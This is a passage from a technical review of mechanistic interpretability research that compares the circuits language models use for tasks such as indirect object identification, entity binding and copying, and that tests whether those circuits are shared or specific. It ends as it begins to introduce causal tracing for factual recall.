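The content gatherers (11.6, 11.7 and 12.15) attend from the end of the prompt to the question, mostly to the object's name and the word "color". To check that they pass the object's identity to the mover heads, Merullo and colleagues blocked the content gatherers' attention to the question. Accuracy fell from 49.6% to 35%, which is close to guessing because the model always names one of the three listed colors. When they did the same to three random heads from those layers, accuracy was 49.9%. Blocking attention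 to the object's name alone was enough to cause the fall. Blocking attention to "color" did no harm, perhaps because the rest of the prompt also shows that the answer is a color.

### Activating the missing heads

Even without intervention, GPT-2 medium was right only about half the time. Merullo and colleagues examined the IOI heads missing from this task's circuit. The inhibition heads were active, but they spread their attention over all three listed colors and the answer to the solved example, so they did nothing to favor the right color. Replacing their output with output from another prompt improved the logit difference by 1–3%. The negative mover attended mostly to the first token, which is often a sign that a head is idle.

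If these four heads can do the same job for colors as for names, making them attend to the wrong colors should help the model find the right one. Merullo and colleagues made all four heads split their attention equally between the two wrong colors. Accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, and the model made no new mistakes.

The inhibition heads provide better evidence than the negative mover. The negative mover lowers the logit of whatever it attends to, so pointing it at two wrong answers would help no matter what the rest of the circuit did. That change alone raised accuracy to 78.1%. Changing only the inhibition heads raised it to 81.5%, and they work mainly by changing where the mover heads attend. After the intervention, the mover heads' attention to the wrong colors fell by 8.7% on average, and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. Both changes are what we would expect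 if the heads work as they do in the IOI circuit. One inhibition head, 12.3, also affects the logits directly, but too weakly to explain the improvement.

The researchers had to know the right answer to set up this experiment, so it tests the circuit but is not a way to improve the model. It also shows a weakness of the 78% overlap figure, because the four heads involved are among the seven counted as differences between the tasks, yet they provide the best evidence that the tasks can use the same mechanism.

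It is unclear why the model does not use these heads properly by itself. Merullo and colleagues suspect that the information about which object the question concerns may be incomplete when the inhibition heads run, because the content gatherers are in layers 11 to 13 and the inhibition heads are in layers 12 and 13.

### How far the sharing extends

Merullo and colleagues chose Colored Objects because they already knew the task and had noticed that it seemed to need a strategy like the one for IOI. The 78% therefore comes from a pair of tasks that was more likely than most to give a high figure. For comparison, they traced two less similar tasks in GPT-2 medium.

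One of the two tasks was greater-than, in which the model has to finish "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. Earlier researchers had traced the circuit for this task in GPT-2 small, where it shares essentially no heads with the IOI circuit. In GPT-2 medium, 3 of the greater-than circuit's 18 components were also in the IOI circuit, all of them induction heads. The other task was naming a country's capital. Four of the 16 components in its circuit also appeared in both the IOI and the Colored Objects circuits. These were mover heads, which here attend to the country's name and raise the logit of its capital.

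Differences in counting exaggerate the contrast with the 78% overlap between IOI and Colored Objects. Nine of the greater-than components and nine of the capitals components are MLP blocks, which that comparison left out. If we count only heads, the IOI circuit contains three of the nine heads for greater-than and four of the seven for capitals. Greater-than still has much less in common with IOI than Colored Objects does, because MLP blocks do most of the number comparison. But the mover heads seem to take part in tasks whose earlier processing is quite different.

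The two tasks also shared individual heads less obviously in larger models. In a preliminary analysis, Merullo and colleagues listed the ten heads with the largest direct effect on the logits for each task. GPT-2 large had five heads on both lists, and GPT-2 XL had none. Five of the IOI heads in GPT-2 XL still behaved the same way on Colored Objects, four as movers and one as a negative mover, but other heads had larger effects on that task. Merullo and colleagues think this happens because a larger network has more ways to reach the same answer.

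### Sequences and string edits

One would expect tasks that are more obviously alike to share more of their circuits. *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (Lan, Torr and Barez, 2023) traced the circuits for three such tasks in GPT-2 small, in which the model continues a sequence of numerals, number words or months. In a typical month prompt, three people are born in February, March and April, and the model has to give the month for a fourth. The numeral version uses the same sentences with 2, 3 and 4.

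Four heads mattered for all three sequences. Removing any one of them from the circuit lowered performance by more than a quarter on every task, and removing MLP block 9 lowered it by more than 90%. Lan and colleagues also worked out what most of these parts do:

- Head 4.4 links neighboring members of a sequence. Given shuffled numerals and ordered months in the same prompt, it linked only the months.
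- Head 7.11 carries information about the sequence to the last word.
- Head 9.1 attends to the latest member and raises the logit of the one that follows it.
- MLP block 9 seems to do most of the work of finding the next member, since the right answer usually becomes the model's best guess only after this block.

This is better evidence than an overlap count because the parts function similarly for numbers and months. But their importance varies by task. Removing head 4.4 reduced performance by 73% on months but only by about a third on numerals and number words.

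Lan and colleagues found similar heads in Llama-2-7B, a much larger model, and tested whether arithmetic depends on them. When they ablated the heads in any of the three sequence circuits, the model failed on 92–100% of two-digit addition and subtraction prompts. Ablating random sets of heads caused failures on only 20–33%. They conclude that arithmetic and sequence continuation share circuits. However, the random ablations control only for the number of heads removed. If the sequence circuits include heads that the model needs for any sensible answer, ablating them would break arithmetic even if it shared nothing else with sequence continuation. Ruling that out would require ablating the same heads on unrelated tasks.

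*Circuit Compositions* uses a more controlled setting, with a small model trained only on ten string operations. Its circuits consist of individual neuron-level activations. The circuit for writing a string twice could also copy a string once with 90% accuracy, and the circuit for swapping the first and last symbols could copy a string with 65% accuracy. The copying circuit had 0% accuracy on writing a string twice and 16% on swapping. Copying may well be part of the harder operations, which would explain why transfer works in only one direction.

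Scores from such tests can mislead when two tasks have mostly the same output. On the swapping task, the copying circuit's output probabilities matched the full model's with a score of 0.64 out of 1. But swapping changes only the first and last symbols. The circuit was still copying, and it scored 0.01 at the positions where the two tasks' correct outputs differ.

The researchers also merged the circuits for writing a string twice and for reversing it. Separately, these circuits were nearly useless for repeating only the last symbol (6% and 0% accuracy), but a circuit containing the parts of both reached 78%. This suggests that the model builds some operations from common parts. However, merging did not preserve all of the original circuits' abilities. The merged circuit's accuracy on reversing was only 10%, compared with 96% for the reversing circuit alone.

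### Parts that every task needs

The doubt about the arithmetic result applies more widely. Li and Subramani argue that all three of these projects treated shared components as a sign of a shared algorithm without checking whether the components are simply necessary for every task. To separate the two explanations, they chose six tasks, several of which have little in common: IOI, two-digit addition, evaluating true-or-false expressions, a multiple-choice question about an object's color, and an easy and a hard set of science questions. They used five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, and followed the same procedure for each model and task:

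1. For each of 1,000 examples, estimate how much every part of the model affects the answer, and keep the top 10%.
2. Build the task's circuit from the parts that recur in at least half of the examples.
3. Measure the specificity gap (the extra harm from ablating the task's own circuit rather than another task's) on 200 new examples, with zeros as the replacement values.

They did this separately for components (heads and MLP blocks) and for neurons. They estimated the effects in step 1 in two ways, with EAP-IG, a gradient-based method that Hanna and colleagues developed, and with relevance patching (RelP), which changes how the gradients are calculated.

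| Parts | Method | Median share of an example's circuit that recurs | Specificity gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 |

The component circuits were stable but not specific. Even the average gap of 5.4 points comes almost entirely from the two Gemma models, where the gaps were about 13 points, while the gaps in the other three models were roughly zero. Replacing activations with averages instead of zeros barely changed the results.

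Li and Subramani then divided each pair of component circuits into shared parts and parts exclusive to one circuit. For every task except addition, ablating the shared parts did the most harm. The parts exclusive to a task generally mattered no more to that task than to the others. For addition, however, ablating the exclusive parts removed 95% of its accuracy, compared with 25% for other tasks. This exception makes the general result more convincing because it shows that the test can detect specialized components when a model has them.

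Neuron circuits were specific but unstable. IOI was an extreme case, since ablating the neurons that recurred across its examples did not lower accuracy at all. To see whether features offered a compromise, Li and Subramani repeated the experiment in Gemma 2 2B with features from sparse autoencoders, networks trained to break a model's activity into a small number of active directions. Feature circuits were about as specific as neuron circuits. The average gap was 28.3% of a task's normal accuracy for features and 29.7% for neurons. Feature circuits were only a little more stable. On average, 17.3% of an example's features recurred, compared with 9.4% of its neurons, and most of that difference came from addition.

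The feature experiment also suggests why IOI was an exception. Ablating the 256 features common to its examples left accuracy at 100%, but ablating the features that mattered most on each prompt made the right name more than 100,000 times less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the common features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary between prompts. A fixed set of heads could still perform the task, since the same mover head would have to carry "Mary" on one prompt and "Rachel" on the next.

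### How far the results conflict

The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to, partly because they concern different parts of the model. Merullo and colleagues compared only attention heads, whereas most of the components that Li and Subramani found in all six circuits of Llama-3.2-3B were MLP blocks. The effect of including MLP blocks is clearest in Gemma 2 2B, which has only 26 of them. Keeping the top 10% of components leaves about 24 per example, nearly all of them MLP blocks, so the circuits for any two tasks could differ only slightly. In the Gemma models, the circuits for IOI and for true-or-false expressions were identical.

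MLP blocks can't account for the whole result, though. In the Llama and Qwen models, heads made up between half and three-quarters of the components in the EAP-IG circuits, and the specificity gaps were still below 3 points. Because the experiment ablated heads and blocks together, it didn't measure how specific the heads are by themselves. Repeating it with heads alone, including the 25 that IOI and Colored Objects share, could settle this.

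The overlap figures are not directly comparable either. Li and Subramani found that two methods can produce very different circuits for the same task, so the 78% overlap from path patching might have been much higher or lower with another method. The figure would be more informative if the same method had also been used to measure overlap between unrelated tasks. The greater-than and capitals circuits partly provide this comparison, but they are only two cases, and the counts include MLP blocks.

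The intervention on Colored Objects is good evidence that the connection between the inhibition heads and the mover heads does the same job in both tasks. The mover heads attended less to exactly the colors at which the researchers had directed the inhibition heads, and there would be no particular reason for this if the mover heads were merely parts that any task needs. The result doesn't show how many other tasks use the connection, and Merullo and colleagues say that they could not confirm its generality beyond the tasks they studied.

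Li and Subramani also consider a reply to their own objection. Reuse may be how models generalize, because a model that has learned general ways of finding and combining information can apply them to text unlike any it has seen. On this view, circuits should overlap, and their shared parts are worth studying in their own right.

Head 18 of layer 15, one of the three heads common to all six tasks in Llama-3.2-3B, looks like a part of this kind. It directs 74% of its attention to the body of the prompt, a larger share than 99.9% of the model's heads do. It directs 47% of its attention to the names in IOI, 47% to the truth values in the true-or-false task, and 34% to the digits in the addition task. Li and Subramani measured only where the head attends, so it may still use the information differently in each task.

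The reply is persuasive for mover heads, whose function researchers have tested on two tasks. It is weaker for the shared MLP blocks, because nobody has yet shown what they contribute to all six tasks. If a circuit does consist mostly of general parts, someone who edits or removes them to change one behavior will probably change others too.

### Between shared and specific

Parts of a model may not be simply general or specialized. In *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, Zheng and Shi (2026) studied how a true but irrelevant statement can distract a model. For instance, after "The capital of Japan is Tokyo", Llama-3.1-8B becomes more likely to give "Tokyo" as the capital of China. For each of 19 relations, such as country and capital or whole and part, they searched for the 80 heads whose ablation best restored the model's preference for the right answer. They then tried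 each set on the other relations.

Heads transferred better between relations in the same family than between relations in different families. Zheng and Shi measured the share of the lost preference that each set of heads restored. Heads found on the tested relation restored 0.512 more than the average set. Heads from another relation in the same family restored 0.069 more than average, and heads from a different family restored 0.054 less.

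The searches returned different heads for each relation, but most of the effect came from heads that many of the searches found. A set of these common heads scored 1.350, where 1 means that ablation fully undid the distraction, while a set of rarely found heads scored 0.082. A single search on a mixture of all the relations found heads that scored 1.464, slightly better than the average of 1.404 for heads chosen separately for each relation. So head sets that look different may share the heads that produce most of the effect, with the remaining heads contributing a little or only adding noise to the overlap figure.

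Hanna and colleagues also found that the circuits for any two of their tasks in GPT-2 small shared at least a quarter of their components, so a moderate overlap may mean very little. The circuits for two variants of greater-than, one with prices and the other with a list of numbers, had an overlap of 0.64, and each worked well on the other's task. The circuits for capitals and categories had a similar overlap, but only one worked well on the other's task. Which parts two circuits share matters more than how many, because a few connections are essential, often including the one from the input to the first MLP block.

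Comparing connections instead of components reveals some of these differences. Most pairs of tasks shared 5–15% of their connections, while the greater-than variants shared about 40%. The capitals and categories tasks had many components in common, but not an unusually large share of their connections. Hanna and colleagues recommend running each task's circuit on the other task and working out what its components do there.

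### The same head under a new instruction

A transfer test shows whether a circuit is sufficient for a new task, but its heads may still behave differently there. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) reports both consistent and changed behavior in a class of heads whose outputs represent the task the model has to do. When the researchers changed the style of the prompt but kept the task, 73% of these heads stayed the same on average, and so did their outputs. Similar tasks, such as recalling different kinds of facts, shared many of these heads, while unrelated tasks often used others. When one head served several tasks, its output often differed between them.

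In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) isolated the effect of the task by keeping the facts in the prompt constant. Each prompt states whether A links to B, B to C, and A to C. Depending on the instruction, the model must judge either whether the first two links form a path or whether A links directly to C. In five models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, they shifted the output of an attention head by a fixed amount and measured the effect on later parts of the model.

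The same shift had different effects under the two instructions. When the question was about the direct link, one early head in the smallest model, Falcon-H1-1.5B, influenced a later head more than twice as strongly as under the other instruction, and its small negative influence on another head almost vanished. A list of the heads involved would not show either change.

Mohapatra and Bassett then edited the early activations of Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B so that the models answered about the link from B to C, while the written instruction still asked about the link from A to B. The same later heads now responded mainly to the second link. To check whether the edit had also changed how the heads affect each other, they built a simple formula for one head's effect on another before the edit, and another for after it. In Gemma, the formula for the condition being tested predicted a head's response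 with 53.6% less error than an average of the two formulas. The improvement in Qwen was only 5.0%, so the evidence for this change is much stronger in Gemma.

Whether these heads have a new role depends on how we describe the old one. The edit changed a head's role if that role is to respond to the link from A to B, but not if it is to respond to whichever link the task concerns. Mover heads copy names in IOI and colors in Colored Objects, so the claim that they do the same job in both tasks relies on the broader kind of description. Such a description is useful only if it also predicts what a head will do on an untried task, as the IOI circuit did for the inhibition heads.

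## Entity binding and copying: does one circuit cover a whole task?

Comparing the circuits of two tasks assumes that each task has one circuit. Tracing individual prompts cast doubt on this for IOI, where the order of the names changed how GPT-2 small reached its answer. Researchers have since tested the assumption on two other tasks that require the model to look something up earlier in the prompt. They found that different entity binding prompts often needed different circuits, and that copying circuits that looked different performed the same function.

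Entity binding means keeping track of which things in a text belong together. In the usual test, the model reads a list such as "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C" and must complete "Box D contains the" with "key". The pairings are random, so the model has to take them from the prompt rather than from its training.

### Lookup by position

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, traced a circuit for this task in Llama-7B, using lists of seven boxes. It has 72 attention heads in four groups, which work in this order:

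1. At the first mention of box D, heads collect information about its clause.
2. At "Box D" in the question, heads pick up this information from the first mention.
3. At the last word, more heads copy the information from the question.
4. Also at the last word, a final group uses it to attend to "key" and raise that word's logit.

The circuit got the right object on 66% of prompts when every other head was replaced by its average output, the same accuracy as the full model. Random guessing among the seven objects would give 14%.

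Prakash and colleagues found that the heads mainly pass along a position, rather than the letter of the box or the name of the object. To answer a question about box D, the model finds that box D is in the first clause, then fetches the object from that clause. The circuit also still worked after further training, with the same heads recovering 88–97% of the full model's accuracy in three fine-tuned versions of Llama-7B. Two of those versions had become better at the task, and their own circuits had grown to about 175 heads, including most of the original ones.

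Other early evidence came from lists of only two or three pairs, where position explains the model's answers well. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) replaced the activations at single items with activations from another prompt and checked which pairings the model then reported.

### Longer lists

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested the positional account on lists of up to 20 clauses. They proposed two other ways in which a model might find the answer, then wrote pairs of prompts on which the three mechanisms would give different answers. This is one of their pairs:

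| Clause | Original prompt | Source prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | bottle in box C | bottle in box Q |
| 2 | pen in box A | ball in box A |
| 3 | ball in box Q | pen in box C |
| 4 | rock in box N | rock in box N |
| Question | Which box is the rock in? | Which box is the pen in? |

They ran the source prompt and saved the residual stream at the last token, in the last layer before the model retrieves the answer. They then copied it into a run on the original prompt. The new answer depends on what the copied vector contains:

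- **Positional:** The answer is Q. The pen is in the third clause of the source prompt, and the third clause of the original names box Q.
- **Lexical:** The answer is A. The vector contains the word from the question, "pen", and the original prompt puts the pen in box A.
- **Reflexive:** The answer is C. The vector contains a pointer to the source prompt's answer, C, and the model looks for that token in the original prompt.

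If the vector contained none of this information, the model would still answer N.

A transformer needs something like the reflexive mechanism because attention only runs backward. In "The key is in box D", "key" comes before "D", so the vector at "key" can't record which box the key is in. The model therefore can't answer a later question about box D by searching for a word labeled with "D". Instead, it copies a pointer to "key" onto "D". When "D" appears again in the question, the model copies the pointer there and then to the last token, where it uses the pointer to find "key".

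Because C is also the correct answer to the source prompt, the copied vector might have contained the answer itself. To rule this out, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the source prompt so that its answer appeared nowhere in the original prompt. The model then did not give the new answer, as we would expect if the vector held a pointer whose target was missing from that prompt. The model did give the new answer when they copied the vector one layer later, after retrieval, so it was not just avoiding words absent from the prompt.

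In Gemma-2-2B, with lists of 20 clauses, position almost completely determined the answer when it indicated the first or last clause, but only about 20% of answers when it indicated a clause in the middle. The lexical mechanism accounted for most of the remaining answers when the answer came last in its clause, and the reflexive mechanism did when the answer came first. Many of the answers that no mechanism predicted came from clauses close to the one that position indicated, so the positional signal seems to become less precise in the middle of a list.

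Gur-Arieh and colleagues summarized this in a formula for the score of the candidate answer in clause i:

score(i) = w_pos · N(i; p, σ²) + w_lex · [i = l] + w_ref · [i = r]

Here p, l and r are the clauses that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms indicate. N is a bell curve centered on p, with a width σ that depends on p. Each square bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. The positional mechanism therefore raises the scores of p and nearby clauses, while the other two each raise the score of only one clause. The weights w_lex and w_ref can differ from clause to clause.

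They fitted the formula to some of Gemma's answers and compared its predicted probabilities with the model's on the rest, using a similarity score from 0 to 1. The formula scored 0.95 on average. A version that used only position, without blurring, scored 0.44, below the 0.50 for treating all clauses as equally likely. When the answer came first in its clause, removing the reflexive term lowered the score from 0.95 to 0.69, while removing the lexical term lowered it only to 0.94. When the answer came last, the lexical term mattered instead.

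The 20% figure comes from an experiment that makes the mechanisms indicate different clauses. In an ordinary prompt they all indicate the same clause, so the figure doesn't mean that the model usually fails in the middle of a list. It does explain why the positional account looked complete on short lists. Position works best for the first and last clauses, and in a list of two or three, nearly every clause is the first or the last.

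The new account has held up over a much wider range of prompts. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the same pattern in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on two tasks, and in two of those models on ten tasks, whose subjects ranged from music festivals to Python dictionaries. Varying the wording of the clauses made no difference. When they padded short lists with filler sentences to the length of long ones, the results changed little, so the number of clauses matters more than the number of words. But with about 10,000 tokens of filler, the lexical mechanism weakened, and positional information almost disappeared from the first half of the list, except for the first clause.

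### One circuit from two tasks

Methods for finding circuits may not reveal whether prompts of one kind share a mechanism or rely on several. Most of these methods average each connection's estimated effect over the whole dataset, so they return one circuit in either case.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) deliberately mixed two tasks in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. Half of their 600 prompts were additions such as "10 + 50 =" and half were box questions with two boxes. They used the gradient-based method EAP-IG on this mixture to find a circuit with 5% of the connections in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They then tested this circuit, and circuits found on each task alone, on 200 new prompts from each task.

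| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The addition and binding circuits are each nearly useless on the other task, but the mixed circuit does at least as well on each task as that task's own circuit. The mixed circuit seems to be mostly the two single-task circuits joined together. Of its connections, 28% appear in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the binding circuit, and 2% in neither. Someone who knew only the mixed dataset and the faithfulness scores would have no reason to suspect two mechanisms.

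The dataset doesn't need equal numbers of prompts from each task. In GPT-2 small, Rai and colleagues mixed prompts for indirect object identification (IOI) with prompts for continuing a repeated sequence of names. Once IOI prompts made up 40% of the dataset, the resulting circuit performed IOI as well as one found using only IOI prompts.

Rai and colleagues found this kind of merging with EAP-IG in all ten combinations of model and task pair that they tried. They also found it in GPT-2 small when they measured every connection's effect directly instead of estimating it from gradients. But with a cruder gradient method, the mixed circuit for addition and binding in Llama scored 0.71 on addition and only 0.08 on binding, so it had mostly captured addition. They therefore claim only that merging can happen without lowering faithfulness.

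### Variants of one task

Even prompts that everyone would count as the same task may rely on different mechanisms, and people are more likely to mix these by accident than to mix addition and box questions. To test this, Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks. Each variant kept the rule for the right answer but changed something else, such as the number of people or boxes, the word order, or the labels ("Person X" instead of "Mary").

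They found a circuit for each variant and ran it on the prompts of comparable variants, testing 136 pairs across three models. They compared the transferred circuit's faithfulness on those prompts with that of the circuit found on them. They counted the transfer as a failure if the transferred circuit fell short by more than random variation between sets of test prompts could explain.

| Task | Transfers both ways | Transfers one way | Transfers neither way |
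|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The seven pairs that failed both ways are the best evidence for separate mechanisms. Three of them come from replacing names with letters in IOI, which failed both ways in every model. In GPT-2 small, the name circuit scored 0.56 on letters, compared with 0.83 for the letter circuit. The letter circuit scored 0.60 on names, compared with 0.73 for the name circuit. The three pairs from entity binding all involve questions about the last of eight boxes. Some of the shortfalls are small, however. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the circuit for the eighth box scored 0.92 on questions about the fourth, compared with 0.98 for the fourth box's own circuit.

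Changing the form of a prompt does not always change the mechanism, since no pair of prompt forms failed in both directions on the addition or repeated-sequence tasks. The circuit for symbolic addition worked just as well on "What is the addition of 20 and 40?" Two addition pairs failed in one direction, each by only about 0.03.

In binding, transfer could succeed in one direction and fail by much more in the other. On questions about the eighth box in Qwen, the first box's circuit scored 0.27, while the eighth box's circuit scored 0.93. On questions about the first box, the eighth box's circuit scored 1.22, which counts as a successful transfer. The paper's main text describes the failure as a fall from 0.93 to 0.27, but in its full results the first box's circuit scored 0.80 on its own prompts.

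The 1.22 score shows a weakness in the count. A circuit fails only if it scores too low, so one that scores far above the full model still passes. The original IOI circuit would pass on prompts that repeat both names, even though it misrepresented the model there. Some of the 43 pairs counted as transferring both ways may therefore be less alike than the count suggests.

The three binding mechanisms don't neatly explain the differences between boxes. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that position dominates at both ends of a list, which would suggest that the first and last boxes use similar circuits. But in Qwen, those two circuits were the least alike, with an overlap of 0.41, and overlap fell steadily as the boxes got further apart. Perhaps different heads detect early and late clauses, but neither study tested this.

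Overlap was generally a poor guide to transfer. Median overlap was 0.45 for pairs that transferred in neither direction, 0.55 for pairs that transferred in one, and 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both. Even two circuits found on separate halves of the same variant overlapped by only 0.58.

Rai and colleagues propose grouping prompts before looking for circuits. Their method records which connections seem to matter on each prompt, clusters prompts with similar records, and finds a circuit for each cluster. When they applied it to mixtures of different tasks, no cluster contained prompts from more than one task. For the seven pairs that failed both ways, it also put most prompts from the two variants into different clusters. In four of those seven, different circuits clearly worked on different variants, compared with two with random grouping. For the other 129 pairs, clustering was not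 consistently better than random grouping. Rai and colleagues treat the clusters as hypotheses to test, which seems right given these results.

### Different circuits for the same copying task

The opposite mistake is to see two mechanisms where there is one. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) studies a simpler task than binding. The prompt consists of five random words, a target word, ten unrelated words, and the first five words again. The model has to give the target word next. The words' meaning doesn't matter, and how common they are shouldn't either.

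Makou and colleagues varied only how common the words were in the models' training text. They used four frequency bands, matched for word length, and a control condition that drew on all four. For each condition, they generated three sets of prompts. They then found a circuit for each set in each of five Pythia models (70 million to 1.4 billion parameters), 75 circuits in total. They used ACDC, which tests connections one at a time and removes those that barely affect the output.

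The circuits looked specialized. Two circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than two from different bands, by 0.013 to 0.032, and the difference was statistically reliable in every model. In the smallest model, on average, 74% of a circuit's connections appeared in all five conditions, compared with 27% in the largest. Larger models may have developed more connections specific to particular kinds of words. In the four larger models, circuits for rarer words were also bigger.

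When Makou and colleagues ran the circuits on each other's prompts, most of the apparent specialization disappeared. In the largest model, circuits averaged 88% accuracy on their own band and 86% on the others, and the gap was about as small in the other four models. The researchers use the term "phantom specialization" for circuits that differ in structure without a corresponding difference in what they do.

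They then looked for a core shared by the five conditions. In the largest model, the connections common to all five recovered only 14% of a full circuit's accuracy. Connections found in at least three of the five closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in every model above 70 million parameters, so the 14% result does not show that the rest of each circuit was specialized. Most of the heads that usually carry out such copying, including induction heads, were in the part common to all conditions.

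Makou and colleagues also added band-specific connections, which they define as those found in only one condition, to the common core and measured the gain in accuracy. The gain on other bands was 81–97% of the gain on the band the connections came from. However, the average gains match the gap between the core and the full circuit in all five models, so the test appears to have restored all of the circuit's connections outside the core. If so, it is another way of measuring how well whole circuits transfer and doesn't isolate the connections unique to one band.

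In a separate experiment that didn't depend on the circuits, Makou and colleagues copied the residual stream at the last position from a prompt in one band into a prompt from another. In the four larger models, the output matched the source prompt's target at least 94% of the time. The results were almost the same when both prompts came from the same band, which is good evidence that the models represent the answer in the same way for rare and common words.

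The structural differences are most likely due to redundancy. If a model can pass the same information along several routes, ACDC can remove one and keep another, and a small difference in the prompts may determine which one remains. Repeated searches within a single band support this explanation. In the largest model, only 21–27% of connections appeared in all three circuits for the same band, yet a circuit from one search worked just as well on the prompts from another.

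### Could the test have found a real difference?

To check that their test could have detected specialization, Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. The first token determined whether the model should copy a word from the prompt, as in the main task, or ignore the prompt and answer from a memorized table. Seven of the models learned both rules. In six of those, ablating groups of components confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and that recalling memorized answers depended on MLP blocks.

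The same procedure detected the difference in all six models. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.79 on average and worked almost perfectly on each other's prompts. Circuits for different rules overlapped by 0.21, and the connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. This control makes the copying result much more convincing. However, competing mechanisms inside a large pretrained model may be harder to separate than two rules that researchers taught to a small model.

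The way researchers test a circuit affects what they find. Many studies select a set of components and keep all of their outgoing connections, including ones the search did not select. Makou and colleagues tested the common core with and without these extra connections. Keeping them raised its accuracy by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and by 85 in the largest. A core that recovered only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy could therefore look almost complete. The extra connections could also make two circuits seem interchangeable when each works on the other's prompts only because of those connections.

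### How interchangeable the copying circuits are

The averages don't show that transfer depended on direction. In the largest model, circuits for rarer words reached 92% accuracy on common words, but circuits for common words reached only 72% on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, since the circuits for rarer words are larger and contain most of the connections in the circuits for common words. This explanation fits their results when they repeated the main tests on subject-verb agreement, where a model has to choose "is" or "are" despite a nearby noun of the opposite number. There, circuits for rarer words were not consistently larger, and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models. Band-specific connections again transferred well, providing 94–99% as much benefit on other bands as on their own.

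A small accuracy advantage for a circuit's own band, 0.016 to 0.029, also remained in all five models on the copying task. It disappeared when Makou and colleagues replaced activations with zeros instead of the usual activations from another prompt, and they suggest that the usual method had created it. The evidence for this is weak in the larger models, because zeros reduced their circuits to near-chance accuracy, leaving little room for an advantage to appear. Replacing activations with averages disrupted the models less, and the advantage was still not statistically significant.

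Makou and colleagues also acknowledge that their circuits can't show where in the prompt a connection matters, because each connection is either kept or removed at every word. If rare and common words used the same connection at different positions, their circuits would still appear interchangeable. This matters because the choice of positions accounted for the IOI circuit's misleading success on prompts with extra repeats. The copying prompts all have the same layout, which reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. They also didn't look at features inside a component, where rare and common words might still be handled differently. Their results come from one family of fairly small models, two tasks, and one kind of variation.

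### Running circuits on each other's prompts

The mixing experiment shows that one circuit can score well on a dataset whose prompts use two different mechanisms, and the copying experiment shows that very different circuits can implement the same mechanism. So researchers can't tell from a high score on one dataset, or from a difference in structure, whether two sets of prompts use the same mechanism. They have to find a circuit for each set separately and run it on the other set's prompts, because the circuit found on the mixture of addition and binding would score well on both tasks.

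Transfer in only one direction is the hardest result to interpret, and it occurred in 86 of the 136 pairs that Rai and colleagues tested. It may mean that one variant's mechanism includes the other's, or that the two partly overlap. In the copying task, the likely explanation was that some circuits were larger. Size differences can't fully explain the 86 pairs, because Rai and colleagues gave every circuit 5% of the model's connections. But Kisako and colleagues found that a fixed size can itself make a circuit seem more general than it is. Repeating the tests with the smallest adequate circuit for each variant would help separate these explanations.

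To design a transfer test, researchers must also guess where the mechanism might change. For entity binding, the position of the box was a good guess because earlier work had suggested that it mattered. Word frequency was a reasonable guess for copying, since earlier researchers had found that models copy rare words less accurately, but it made little difference to the mechanism. When a transfer fails, the score doesn't show what the two circuits do differently. The paired prompts of Gur-Arieh and colleagues can show what information a model uses to find an answer, but not which heads supplied it, because the researchers copied the whole residual stream. Using such prompts on the separate circuits for the first and eighth boxes could show whether the circuits use different mechanisms or carry out the same mechanism with different heads.

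## Factual recall: where facts seem to be stored

To complete "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle", a model has to draw the answer from its weights, whereas in binding and copying tasks the prompt contains all the necessary information. Researchers have looked for the part of the network that supplies such answers, partly because they hope to correct wrong facts by changing a few weights. Most use prompts that give a subject (the Space Needle) and a relation (being located in), and have the model fill in the object (Seattle).

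### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing, a form of activation patching that uses noise instead of a second prompt. It compares three runs of the model:

1. In the clean run, the model reads the normal prompt, and the researchers save all its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" before the first layer. The model can no longer tell which landmark the prompt is about, so the probability of "Seattle" falls.
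3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but put back one saved activation, at one token and one layer, and let the model continue from there.

They repeat the third run for every token and layer. The indirect effect of an activation is the amount by which restoring it raises the probability of the right answer:

indirect effect = P(Seattle, with noise and one activation restored) − P(Seattle, with noise)

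Meng and colleagues applied this to 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at the last token of the subject, in layer 15, recovered 8.7 points, nearly half the loss. Activations at the end of the prompt in the last layers also had large effects, as expected, because the model produces its answer there.

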